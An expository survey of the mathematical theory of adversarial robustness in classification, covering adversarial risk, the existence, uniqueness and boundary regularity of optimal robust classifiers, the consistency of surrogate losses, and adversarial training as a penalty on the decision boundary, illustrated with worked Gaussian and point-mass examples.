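# The mathematics of adversarial robustness: geometric analysis, optimal transport and differential equations

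## Adversarial examples and how mathematicians framed the problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. The mathematician Higham (2026) describes one made from a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being". After a change to the pixels that left the scan looking the same to people, a state-of-the-art AI system transcribed "not" as "now". Higham judges that all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible. Attacks can also work without access to a digital file. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, point to stickers that prevent systems from recognising stop signs and to voice commands that people cannot hear.

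*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) traces research on the problem back more than two decades. The problem drew wide attention only after Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and then Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, studied it in image classifiers in the early 2010s. Much of the work since has gone into building attacks and defences, but mathematicians have mostly asked how well any classifier could do against such an adversary and what the best classifier would look like.

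### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in a photograph, and returns a label y. If the only labels are 0 and 1, the classifier is completely determined by the region A of inputs that it labels 1. Every input outside A gets the label 0, and the edge of A is the decision boundary. García Trillos and Jacobs (2023) use this description in *An Analytical and Geometric Perspective on Adversarial Robustness*, a survey for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.

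The data come from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). Two class densities, ρ₀ and ρ₁, describe where the inputs labelled 0 and 1 lie. The total mass of each density is its class's share of the data, so a class with 30% of the data has a density with total mass 0.3.

A loss ℓ is a number for how bad an answer is. The 0-1 loss is the bluntest, with 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. (Neural networks return probabilities, not bare labels, and their training uses smoother losses.) The average loss over the data is the standard risk, and with the 0-1 loss it is simply the error rate:

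$$R_0(A)=\int_{A}\rho_0(x)\,dx+\int_{A^c}\rho_1(x)\,dx .$$

The first integral measures the 0s that fall inside A, and the second measures the 1s that fall in its complement Aᶜ. We can minimize the sum by considering each point separately, including x in A if ρ₁(x) is larger than ρ₀(x) and leaving it out otherwise. This gives the Bayes classifier. No method can have a lower error, because the same input can carry either label where the classes overlap.

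Suppose an adversary can change each input before it reaches the classifier. The adversary knows the classifier and the right label, and may move x to any x′ within a distance ε, called the adversarial budget. Which changes the budget allows depends on the norm used to measure distance. For images, a common choice is the maximum norm, which limits the change in each pixel separately. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at a budget of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's full range.

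The adversarial risk is the average loss when the adversary always makes the most damaging move:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

With the 0-1 loss, an input labelled 0 counts as an error as soon as some point of A lies within reach. Each integral therefore runs over a fattened region:

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\int_{A^{\varepsilon}}\rho_0(x)\,dx+\int_{(A^c)^{\varepsilon}}\rho_1(x)\,dx ,$$

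where the superscript ε adds to a set every point that a move of length at most ε can bring into it. The two fattened regions overlap in a band around the decision boundary. Any input in that band is an error, whichever label it carries.

Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, means choosing the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

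Here 𝓕 is the family of classifiers the learner can choose from. In practice these are neural networks of some fixed design. In the idealised, non-parametric setting of many of the theorems, 𝓕 contains every measurable classifier, which for practical purposes allows any decision region one could describe. The learner chooses a classifier first, and the adversary then responds to it. When engineers train a real network, they replace the expectation with an average over the training examples and the exact maximum with an approximate search, such as a step in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

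Frank explains that R_ε, unlike R₀, cannot be minimised point by point. The label at x now affects the loss at every input within ε of x, so the learner has to choose the whole region at once. The region's geometry matters because a ragged boundary puts more inputs within the adversary's reach than a smooth one does.

The definition also rests on a disputable choice about what counts as an error, since it compares the answer at x′ with the label of the original x. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, contrast this with a version that compares the answer at x′ with the true label at x′. A perfect labelling rule has zero risk at any budget under this alternative, but it can have positive risk under the usual definition, because an input near the true boundary and its altered copy may belong to different classes. The usual definition therefore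 measures mistakes in the everyday sense only while ε is too small to change the input's true class. At larger budgets it measures how sensitive the answer is to tampering.

### Two normal distributions on a line

The simplest fully solvable case has inputs on a line. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with variance 1, class 0 with mean −1 and class 1 with mean 1. If φ is the standard normal density, then ρ₀(x) = ½φ(x + 1) and ρ₁(x) = ½φ(x − 1). The two curves cross at 0, so the Bayes classifier assigns positive numbers to class 1 and negative numbers to class 0. It misclassifies an input from class 0 when the input is positive, that is, more than one standard deviation above its class mean. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The error rate is Q(1), or 15.9%, for class 0 and, by symmetry, for class 1.

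If the cut stays at 0 and the adversary has a budget ε, every 0 that lies above −ε can be misclassified. The point −ε is 1 − ε away from the mean of the 0s, so the error rises to Q(1 − ε). At ε = 0.5 the error is Q(0.5), or 30.9%. The classifier already got 15.9 percentage points of this wrong without the adversary, who adds the other 15.0. At ε = 1 the error is Q(0), which is exactly 50%.

None of this proves that 30.9% is the best possible. Perhaps a cut somewhere else would do better, or a region in several pieces. It would not, and the reason is short. Take a 0 at x and a 1 at x + 2ε. The adversary can move both of them to the midpoint, x + ε. The classifier has only one label to give there, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Now pair off as much of the two classes in this way as their densities allow, which at each x is the smaller of ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x + 2ε). Every region A must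 then satisfy

$$R_\varepsilon(A)\ \ge\ \int \min\{\rho_0(x),\,\rho_1(x+2\varepsilon)\}\,dx\ =\ Q(1-\varepsilon)\qquad(0\le\varepsilon\le 1).$$

The integral is the overlap of two bell curves, each of area ½, with centres at −1 and 1 − 2ε. They cross halfway between, at −ε, and the overlap consists of two tails of area ½Q(1 − ε). The cut at 0 has exactly this error, so nothing beats it. Pydi and Jog prove the result with the same pairing, in the language of optimal transport. (Their class densities each integrate to 1, which puts an extra factor of ½ in their formulas.)

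At ε = 1 the two curves in the integral coincide. The adversary can make the 0s and the 1s indistinguishable, so no rule does better than a coin toss. As the budget grows further, the cut at 0 keeps getting worse, but the optimum stays at 50% because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time whatever the adversary does.

| Budget ε | Error with the cut at 0 | Lowest error of any classifier |
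|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% |

Frank finds all the optimal classifiers for this distribution. Below ε = 1, the threshold at 0 is essentially the only one. At ε = 1 it ties with the two constant classifiers, and above that only the constant classifiers are optimal. Robustness therefore doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy until ε reaches half the distance between the means. Beyond that point, the optimal robust classifier's error on unperturbed data jumps from 15.9% to 50%. The absence of a tradeoff at smaller ε is largely due to the symmetry of the example. When Frank gives the two classes the same mean and different variances, the best boundary depends on ε from the start.

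### Four questions, a workshop and a special issue

García Trillos and Jacobs wrote their *Notices* survey, which appeared in September 2023, partly to recruit. They wanted to show mathematicians how much there was to do, and they organised the subject around four questions:

- What kind of regularisation does an adversary force on a model?
- How much accuracy does robustness cost?
- How does one actually train a model to withstand a particular attack?
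- How low can the adversarial risk go, and can one compute the limit?

Regularisation means anything in training that favours smoother or simpler functions. It comes first on the list because, on their account, attacks work only where a classifier lacks smoothness. If a classifier's output probabilities had a Lipschitz constant of 1, they would never change by more than the input did. An attack with budget ε could then shift them by at most ε, so an invisible change could not turn a confident "dog" into "cat". But it is very hard to train a neural network under such a constraint, and the penalties on network weights that are practical to use do not seem to help. Adversarial training also regularises, in a way that adapts to the data. It is harder to see what it penalises, which gave the analysts a problem to work on.

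The two bell curves answer the question about limits. The pairing argument puts no restriction on A, so the 30.9% bound applies to a neural network as much as to any other rule. García Trillos and Jacobs suggest using such bounds as a benchmark for real training and as a guide to choosing ε, for which they know of no general method. But a bound from the non-parametric setting can be far below what any trainable network achieves, and the size of the gap cannot be determined from the bound alone.

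They concede that all four questions are too broad to answer in general, so they work in special settings, often with two classes and no limit on the choice of classifier. They offer what they call a glib summary, "learners minimize perimeter, adversaries find barycenters", meaning that the learner shortens the decision boundary while the adversary pushes the classes towards a common average. The abstract of a talk by García Trillos, *Analysis of adversarial robustness and of other problems in modern machine learning*, has a wider scope, with links to inverse problems and to the differential equations that describe large systems of interacting particles.

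García Trillos, Jose Blanchet of Stanford and Leon Bungert of Würzburg organised a five-day workshop at the Casa Matemática Oaxaca in Mexico for 17 to 22 August 2025. They invited mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and data scientists. Their main aim, according to the Banff International Research Station's announcement, *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning*, was to strengthen the field's theoretical foundations. They also hoped to explain existing defences and find new ones with a theoretical basis.

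Bungert was by then also editing a special issue of the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* with Higham and Laura Thesing of Munich. In their call for papers, which Cambridge University Press published with a deadline at the end of 2024, the editors acknowledged that researchers had many notions of robustness but no unified one. Researchers also lacked reasonable estimates of how much data robust learning requires and did not yet understand the possible trade-off with accuracy.

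In their editorial *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, published on 6 January 2026, Bungert, Higham and Thesing describe a growing number of mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who see adversarial robustness as a new research field. The tools they name are geometric analysis, partial differential equations, optimal transport, applied statistics and numerical analysis. They argue in a single sentence that a complete understanding needs both extensive evaluation on realistic data and rigorous analysis. One reason to combine them is that an experiment can show that the known attacks fail, but not that every attack would. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that many proposed defences later fell to stronger attacks. A theorem can cover every attack within the budget, but often only for a classifier that nobody could train.

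The issue leans heavily towards theory, as its editors intended. Of the ten articles they summarise, three concern the best robust classifier: whether it exists when there are many classes, in what sense it is unique, and how fast it approaches the Bayes classifier as the budget shrinks. Another treats the gradient-sign attack, one of the earliest, as a numerical scheme for a continuous-time process. Two are about limits on what can be achieved, including a task involving neural networks that no algorithm can carry out. The article on existence leaves open how its results might extend to neural networks, an extension that would be needed to connect the theory with the experiments.

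Researchers in different fields ask different questions about the same min-max problem. Analysts ask where the best robust boundary lies. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound its distance from the Bayes boundary in terms of ε. Statisticians ask how well a classifier can perform when it is learned from a finite sample. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) determine how close the adversarial risk can come to the ordinary Bayes error for a given sample size and attack budget, while Kim and Kwon study how the lowest adversarial risk varies from one sample to the next. Theoretical computer scientists ask how many labelled examples a learner needs to do nearly as well under attack as the best classifier in a fixed family. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that,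 in the worst case over data distributions, this number is the same as for ordinary learning up to a constant factor. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether repeated runs of adversarial training can be used to build such a learner in a computationally efficient way.

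## Does a best robust classifier exist, and does training find it?

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a region A with the lowest possible adversarial risk:

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\inf_{B}R_\varepsilon(B),$$

where B ranges over all measurable regions. For the two bell curves below ε = 1, the cut at 0 is such a region, because its error matches a bound that no classifier can beat. Most distributions offer no such shortcut, and an infimum need not be a minimum. The function 1/x² comes as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it, and a sequence of ever better classifiers might likewise have no best one at its end. Building the ordinary Bayes classifier point by point settles its existence, but that method fails against an adversary.

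### Open and closed balls

The risk of a region A is an integral over the fattened region A^ε, so it is defined only if A^ε is measurable. The measurable sets are usually the Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. If the adversary can move an input by any distance strictly less than ε, then A^ε is a union of open balls, one around each point of A. It is therefore open, and its probability is defined.

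If the adversary may also move an input by exactly ε, the balls are closed, and a union of uncountably many closed balls may not be a Borel set. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, warn that the risk integral may then be undefined. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, avoid the problem by using a larger collection, the universally measurable sets. A set is universally measurable if, under every finite Borel measure, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of measure zero. Fattening a universally measurable set gives another universally measurable set, so the closed-ball risk is well defined for all of them.

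The choice between open and closed balls can also change the lowest adversarial risk. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with one input of each class, equally likely and 2ε₀ apart. At a budget of exactly ε₀, the two open balls do not meet, so a classifier can label both correctly and have zero adversarial risk. The closed balls share the midpoint, so the adversary can move both inputs there, and the lowest risk is ½. At every other positive budget, the two models give the same lowest risk.

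García Trillos and colleagues prove that, in general, the open-ball and closed-ball models disagree at no more than countably many budgets. If ε′ is smaller than ε, the closed ball of radius ε′ fits inside the open ball of radius ε, which fits inside the closed ball of radius ε. The lowest open-ball risk at ε therefore lies between the lowest closed-ball risks at ε′ and ε. It can differ from the lowest closed-ball risk at ε only if the latter jumps there. The lowest closed-ball risk never decreases as the budget grows, so it has at most countably many jumps. When the data have a density, the two models agree at every positive budget, since the points at a distance of exactly ε from a region have zero volume.

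### How the existence proofs work

The usual way to prove that a minimum exists is to take regions A₁, A₂, … whose risks approach the infimum, find a subsequence that converges, and check that the risk of the limit is no higher than the infimum. Convergence is the hard part, because the limit may not be a region. For example, as stripes of alternating labels get thinner, they average out to a constant value between the two labels.

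For closed balls, Awasthi and colleagues use the fact that fattening removes thin stripes. Each fattened region is a union of balls of radius ε, and some subsequence of the fattened regions converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The candidate A consists of the points that belong to infinitely many of the corresponding unfattened regions. When A is fattened, it stays within the limit of the fattened regions, so A's risk cannot exceed the infimum. The theorem holds for any norm on d-dimensional space, provided that at least one class has a density. The NeurIPS 2021 version lacked this condition. Ryan Murray pointed out an error caused by one of its definitions, and the corrected version changes the definition and adds the condition. Pydi and Jog also proved existence for closed balls, using optimal transport.

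Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, settled the open-ball case by accepting the grey. They let u(x) be any number from 0 to 1, which one can read as the probability of answering 1 at x. The stripes now have a limit, u = ½. Rewriting the adversarial risk as an error rate plus a kind of perimeter lets them show that such a limit has the lowest possible risk. Randomising also gains nothing, because the risk of u is the average risk of the regions one gets by cutting u off at a threshold t:

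$$R_\varepsilon(u)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon\big(\{u\ge t\}\big)\,dt .$$

If u has the lowest risk, none of these regions can have a lower one, and their average risk is no higher than that of u, so almost every region is also optimal. The limit is determined only up to sets of measure zero, but an adversary can exploit a single badly labelled point, so the proof must also choose a version of the region without such points. The result does not require the data distribution to have a density, so it covers finite samples, and the optimal region is a Borel set.

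The averaging formula holds only for two classes. Suppose three equally likely classes each have one input, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and ε is chosen so that every pair of ε-balls around the inputs overlaps but no point lies in all three. A classifier that gives each point a single label must get one of the two classes wrong in every overlap, so it can protect at most one of the three classes and its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two candidates in each overlap is right half the time for every class under the worst attack, so its risk is ½.

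García Trillos and colleagues let the classifier return probabilities and prove that an optimal classifier exists for any number of classes. They study the open-ball and closed-ball adversaries together with one that can replace the whole data distribution but incurs a penalty for moving its mass. If the penalty is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer ones, some solution to the penalized problem also solves the closed-ball problem. For all but countably many values of ε, it solves the open-ball problem as well. This solution is a Borel function, which for two classes improves on the earlier closed-ball theorems that guaranteed only a universally measurable classifier.

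A modest change to the adversary can make it unclear again whether a best robust classifier exists. Awasthi and colleagues left the question open for attacks that rotate the input or rescale each coordinate. Morris and Murray (2024) noted in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that nobody had proved existence for a probabilistic variant, in which an attack succeeds only if more than a fixed share of random perturbations would change the label.

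### Certifiable points and free points

A point is certifiable for a region A if the whole ε-ball around it has the same label as the point itself. No attack within the budget can change the answer there. An input escapes the adversary exactly when it sits at a certifiable point with the right label, so

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=1-\rho_1(C_1)-\rho_0(C_0),$$

where C₁ and C₀ are the sets of certifiable points labelled 1 and 0, and ρ₁(C₁) is the mass of class 1 inside C₁. Points closer than ε to the decision boundary are never certifiable. No classifier that uses both labels can be certifiable everywhere.

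Let A be an optimal region. The open ε-balls around the points of C₁ lie inside A, and their union is called the opening of A. The open ε-balls around the points of C₀ lie outside A, and the set they leave uncovered is called the closing of A. Bungert and colleagues proved that any measurable region B that contains the opening and lies within the closing is also optimal. Replacing A with B leaves the label of every ball unchanged, so every point that was certifiable for A is certifiable for B with the same label, and the risk of B is no higher than that of A. The points between the opening and the closing can therefore have either label without affecting the risk.

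The opening of A is inner regular, meaning that at each point of its boundary an ε-ball touches from inside. It omits any sliver of A too thin to hold such a ball. The closing of A is outer regular, meaning that an ε-ball touches from outside, and it fills any crack too thin to hold one. Neither operation raises the adversarial risk, even if A is not optimal. Awasthi and colleagues suggest this could be useful in training, since local changes near the boundary could typically improve a classifier with such slivers or cracks.

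Bungert and colleagues give an example with infinitely many best robust classifiers. It has four inputs in the plane, each with probability ¼. Those at (ε, ε) and (−ε, −ε) have label 1, and those at (ε, −ε) and (−ε, ε) have label 0. Neighbouring inputs are 2ε apart, so their open ε-balls touch without overlapping. A classifier has zero risk if the region it labels 1 contains both balls of class 1 and avoids both balls of class 0. The smallest such region consists of the two balls of class 1, and the largest is everything outside the two balls of class 0. With closed balls, each point of contact would belong to balls of both classes, and the lowest risk would be ½.

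The origin lies in the gap between the four balls, at a distance of √2ε from every input and so beyond the adversary's reach. For its label to follow from the certifiable points, it would have to lie in an ε-ball with a single label, centred at some point c less than ε away. Suppose that label is 1. The ball must then miss both balls of class 0, which puts c at least 2ε from p = (ε, −ε) and at least 2ε from −p. But

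$$|c-p|^2+|c+p|^2=2|c|^2+2|p|^2=2|c|^2+4\varepsilon^2 .$$

The left side is at least 8ε², so |c| is at least √2ε, which contradicts the assumption that c is less than ε from the origin. The same argument rules out label 0. The origin is therefore a free point for every optimal classifier, and none of these classifiers can be reconstructed from its certifiable points alone.

### How smooth the boundary can be

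If a region is both inner and outer regular in the Euclidean norm, its boundary is of class C^{1,1}. This means that the boundary has a tangent direction everywhere, and that this direction turns by at most a constant times r between nearby points a distance r apart. The example with four inputs shows that an optimal region of this kind need not exist at scale ε. Whichever label the origin gets, the region with that label has to pass between two balls of the other class, through a channel only 2(√2 − 1)ε wide, so no ball of radius more than about 0.41ε fits into the channel.

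Bungert and colleagues nevertheless prove that, for any data distribution and any budget in the Euclidean norm, some optimal region has a boundary of class C^{1,1/3}. Such a boundary has no corners, but over a short distance r its direction can change by up to a constant times r^{1/3}, compared with a constant times r for a C^{1,1} boundary. The proof draws the boundary through the free points, where the ratio of the smoothed distances to the opening and to the complement of the closing equals a suitable constant. Bungert and colleagues do not claim that 1/3 is the best possible exponent. They think it plausible that some optimal region has a C^{1,1} boundary, but they do not expect a smoother one in general.

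The theorem shows that a smooth optimal region exists. Other optimal regions can be as irregular as the free points allow, and in October 2026 Morris and colleagues still wrote that the regularity of optimal classifiers is not well understood in general. The theorem also doesn't cover the maximum norm, where balls are cubes and the regions that count as regular can have corners.

### When a surrogate loss misleads

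Training does not minimise the 0-1 loss directly, because the loss is flat almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. The network returns a score f(x), and the classifier answers 1 if the score is positive. Training then minimises a surrogate loss φ, a continuous function that never increases and tends to 0 as the score moves further to the correct side. The adversarial surrogate risk is

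$$R_{\varepsilon,\varphi}(f)=\int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x')\big)\,\rho_1(x)\,dx+\int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(-f(x')\big)\,\rho_0(x)\,dx .$$

Popular loss functions such as the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^{−α}), are convex in the score α.

A surrogate loss φ is adversarially consistent for a distribution if every sequence of functions whose adversarial surrogate risk R_{ε,φ} approaches its infimum also has an adversarial 0-1 risk that approaches its infimum. Without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent for every distribution if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) sets out both results and a counterexample.

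On a line, the counterexample has two equally common classes, 0 and 1, both uniform on the interval from −ε to ε. The classes are indistinguishable, so the best possible error is 50%, and a constant answer achieves it at any budget. Now let fₙ(x) = 1/n for every x except 0, and fₙ(0) = −1/n. The classifier answers 1 everywhere except at 0, where it answers 0. With budget ε, the adversary can move every class-1 input to 0 and keep every class-0 input away from 0, so the adversarial error is 100% for every n.

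The surrogate risk gives no sign of this. The adversary can always make the score wrong by 1/n, so the risk is φ(−1/n), which for the hinge loss is 1 + 1/n. At n = 100 this is 1.01. The lowest possible value is 1, because a convex function satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)\big)\ \ge\ \varphi(0)$$

for every score α. The surrogate risk comes within 1% of its optimum while the error is twice what it should be.

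Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed found the exact condition that excludes such cases. A surrogate is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\tfrac12\big(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)\big)\ <\ \varphi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input that is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. The condition requires that some nonzero score has a lower average loss on such an input than a score of 0. For example, with the loss min(1, max(1 − α, 0)), the functions fₙ have a surrogate risk of 1. A constant score of 1 has a loss of 0 on one class and 1 on the other, so its risk is ½. The sequence fₙ therefore no longer approaches the minimum risk.

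| Loss φ(α) | Loss at a score of 0 | Lowest average loss at even odds | Adversarially consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(1 − α, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^{−α}) | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Exponential, e^{−α} | 1 | 1 | No |
| Margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α, 0)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{α−1}) | 0.73 | 0.5 | Yes |

### Uniqueness decides whether convex losses work

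Convex losses fail only for some distributions, and Frank calls the counterexample fairly atypical. Identifying these distributions requires the right notion of uniqueness. Ordinary Bayes classifiers can be treated as the same if they differ only on a set of zero probability. Morris and Murray note that the classifier is unique in this sense if the difference between the two class densities has a slope bounded away from zero wherever the densities are equal. This notion doesn't work under attack, because changing a classifier on a set of zero probability can change its adversarial error. In the uniform example, the whole line and the line without the point 0 differ only on such a set, but their adversarial errors are 50% and 100%.

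Frank instead proposes calling two optimal regions A₁ and A₂ equivalent up to degeneracy if every region between their intersection and their union is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense. This holds for the four point masses, even though they have infinitely many optimal regions, because any region between the intersection and union of two optimal regions still contains both balls of class 1 and avoids both balls of class 0. It does not hold for the uniform example. The empty region (always answering 0) and the whole line (always answering 1) are both optimal, but the line without the point 0 lies between them and is not optimal.

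Frank proves in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) that, for data with a density, a typical convex loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

This answers the question for the two bell curves at every budget. Below ε = 1 the optimum is essentially unique, so minimising the adversarial hinge or logistic risk drives the error to its lowest value. At ε = 1 the two constant classifiers are also optimal, with an error of 50%. The region from −1 to 1 lies between them but has an adversarial error of 92%, so uniqueness fails, as it does for larger budgets. Minimising the surrogate risk can then fail too, for example with a sequence of classifiers that split the line into stripes of length 1 and score them alternately 1/n and −1/n. Every input has both signs within reach, so the adversarial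 error is 100%, while the surrogate risk tends to φ(0), its lowest value.

Under the optimal attack, the shifted bell curves still cross at a single point when ε < 1, and the labels are equally likely only there. Once the adversary can make the curves coincide, the labels are equally likely everywhere. A score of 0 then minimizes a convex loss, so the surrogate risk barely constrains the sign of the score. Frank proves that, in general, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy if and only if some optimal attack leaves exactly even odds with probability zero. It is still an open question which general conditions on the original data would guarantee this.

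Whenever an attack succeeds, the surrogate loss at the attacked input is at least φ(0), so the adversarial error of any f is at most R_{ε,φ}(f)/φ(0). This bound requires no uniqueness assumption. If training brings the true adversarial surrogate risk close to zero, the classifier is robust for any data distribution. Minimizing a convex loss can fail to minimize the adversarial error only when the surrogate risk levels off above zero, which must happen if the adversary can make the classes overlap.

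Consistency describes only a limit, so it doesn't determine how small the surrogate risk must be in practice. Frank's 2025 paper gives rates. For losses that satisfy the Frank and Niles-Weed condition, the excess adversarial error (the amount above its lowest possible value) is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk, defined the same way. A convex loss can have a bound of the same form if the optimal attack keeps the probability of label 1 at least a fixed distance from ½. The bell curves don't meet that requirement even below ε = 1, because this probability passes continuously through ½ at the crossing point. They are covered by a weaker bound, which holds whenever the loss is consistent for the distribution but depends on the distribution. Whether any of these bounds is the best possible is an open question.

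These guarantees also assume that the learner can choose any measurable score function. A loss that is consistent in this setting may not be consistent when the learner has to choose from a restricted family. Awasthi and colleagues describe earlier work in which consistency results for restricted families required some member of the family to reach zero adversarial risk. In experiments without that assumption, various surrogate losses were not consistent.

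## Adversarial training as a penalty on the decision boundary

García Trillos and Jacobs first ask what kind of regularisation an adversary imposes on a model. For linear regression, a few lines of algebra give an exact answer. There is also an exact answer for two-class classification with the 0-1 loss, where the penalty falls on the decision boundary.

### Linear regression

A linear regression model predicts a number y by multiplying each entry of the input x by a weight and adding up the results. Let β be the list of weights, x·β the prediction and r = y − x·β the residual. If the adversary adds Δ to the input, the residual becomes r − Δ·β. The most that a change of size 1 can add to the prediction is the dual norm of the weights:

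$$\|\beta\|_*=\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le 1}\Delta\cdot\beta .$$

With a budget of ε, Δ·β can take any value from −ε‖β‖\_\* to ε‖β‖\_\*. The adversary chooses whichever end of this range pushes the residual further from zero, so the worst absolute error is |r| + ε‖β‖\_\*. Averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}|y-(x+\Delta)\cdot\beta|\Big]=\mathbb{E}\,|y-x\cdot\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_* .$$

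For the absolute loss, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus ε times the dual norm of the weights.

If the budget limits the maximum norm, the worst attack moves every entry of x by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights. With weights 3, −4 and 0 and a budget of 0.1, the attack adds 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 to the error. A Euclidean budget of 0.1 would add 0.5, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The sum of absolute weights is also the penalty in the lasso, a standard statistical method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

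The lasso normally uses the squared loss, for which the match is only approximate. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study the squared adversarial loss, which expands to

$$\mathbb{E}\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\,r^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}|r|+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The lasso replaces the last two terms with a single term λ‖β‖₁, with λ fixed in advance. In adversarial training, the middle term acts like a lasso penalty whose strength grows with the typical residual. This helps to explain why, as Ribeiro and colleagues prove, one can choose a good ε without knowing how noisy y is, while the usual guarantees for the lasso require a λ that depends on the noise. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights as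 ε and λ varied.

The lasso and adversarial training differ most clearly when the model has more weights than data points and can fit its training data exactly. The lasso gives up the exact fit for any positive λ, because a small residual r adds only r² to the loss but allows a reduction in the penalty proportional to |r|. In adversarial training, a small residual adds an amount proportional to ε|r|, while the smaller weights it allows reduce the loss by an amount proportional to ε²|r|. When ε is below a certain threshold, the increase is always larger than the reduction, so adversarial training yields the exact fit with the smallest dual norm.

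### Two strips along the boundary

In the non-parametric setting a classifier has no weights to penalise, only a region A. The fattened region A^ε contains A, because the adversary may leave an input where it is. The class-0 error under attack therefore splits into two parts:

$$\int_{A^\varepsilon}\rho_0\,dx=\int_A\rho_0\,dx+\int_{A^\varepsilon\setminus A}\rho_0\,dx .$$

The class-1 error splits in the same way, with Aᶜ in place of A. The first parts add up to the standard risk. The others, divided by ε, make up the nonlocal perimeter:

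$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\left[\int_{A^\varepsilon\setminus A}\rho_0\,dx+\int_{(A^c)^\varepsilon\setminus A^c}\rho_1\,dx\right],\qquad R_\varepsilon(A)=R_0(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A).$$

Bungert and colleagues proved this identity for any data distribution and any way of measuring distance.

The first integral covers a strip just outside A and counts only the mass of class 0. A point of class 0 in this strip is classified correctly, but the adversary can push it into A. A point of class 1 there is already misclassified, so it belongs to the standard risk. The second integral covers a strip just inside A and counts only the mass of class 1.

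For the two bell curves with the cut at 0 and ε = 0.5, the outer strip runs from −0.5 to 0. It holds Q(0.5) − Q(1), or 15.0%, of class 0, which is 7.5% of all the data. The inner strip runs from 0 to 0.5 and holds 15.0% of class 1, another 7.5% of the data. Together the strips add 15.0% to the standard risk of 15.9%, which gives the adversarial error of 30.9% found earlier. The nonlocal perimeter is the strips' total divided by ε, 0.150/0.5 = 0.30.

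Dividing the mass of a strip by ε gives something like a length. Suppose A is a disc of radius r in the plane and each class has constant density c near the edge of A. For any ε up to r, the outer strip has area π(2rε + ε²) and the inner strip has area π(2rε − ε²). The nonlocal perimeter is therefore 4πrc, the circumference multiplied by the combined density 2c. For other shapes and densities, the corresponding formula is only approximate, and it becomes more accurate as ε shrinks.

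The nonlocal perimeter depends on the data, unlike ordinary length. A boundary has zero nonlocal perimeter if no inputs lie within ε of it, however long or jagged it is, which is why the example with four point masses has infinitely many optimal classifiers. The perimeter also depends on which label the classifier assigns to each side. Swapping the classifier's two labels in the bell-curve example leaves the boundary at 0 but reduces the perimeter from 0.30 to 0.18, because the reversed classifier gets fewer inputs near the boundary right and the adversary has fewer to turn into errors.

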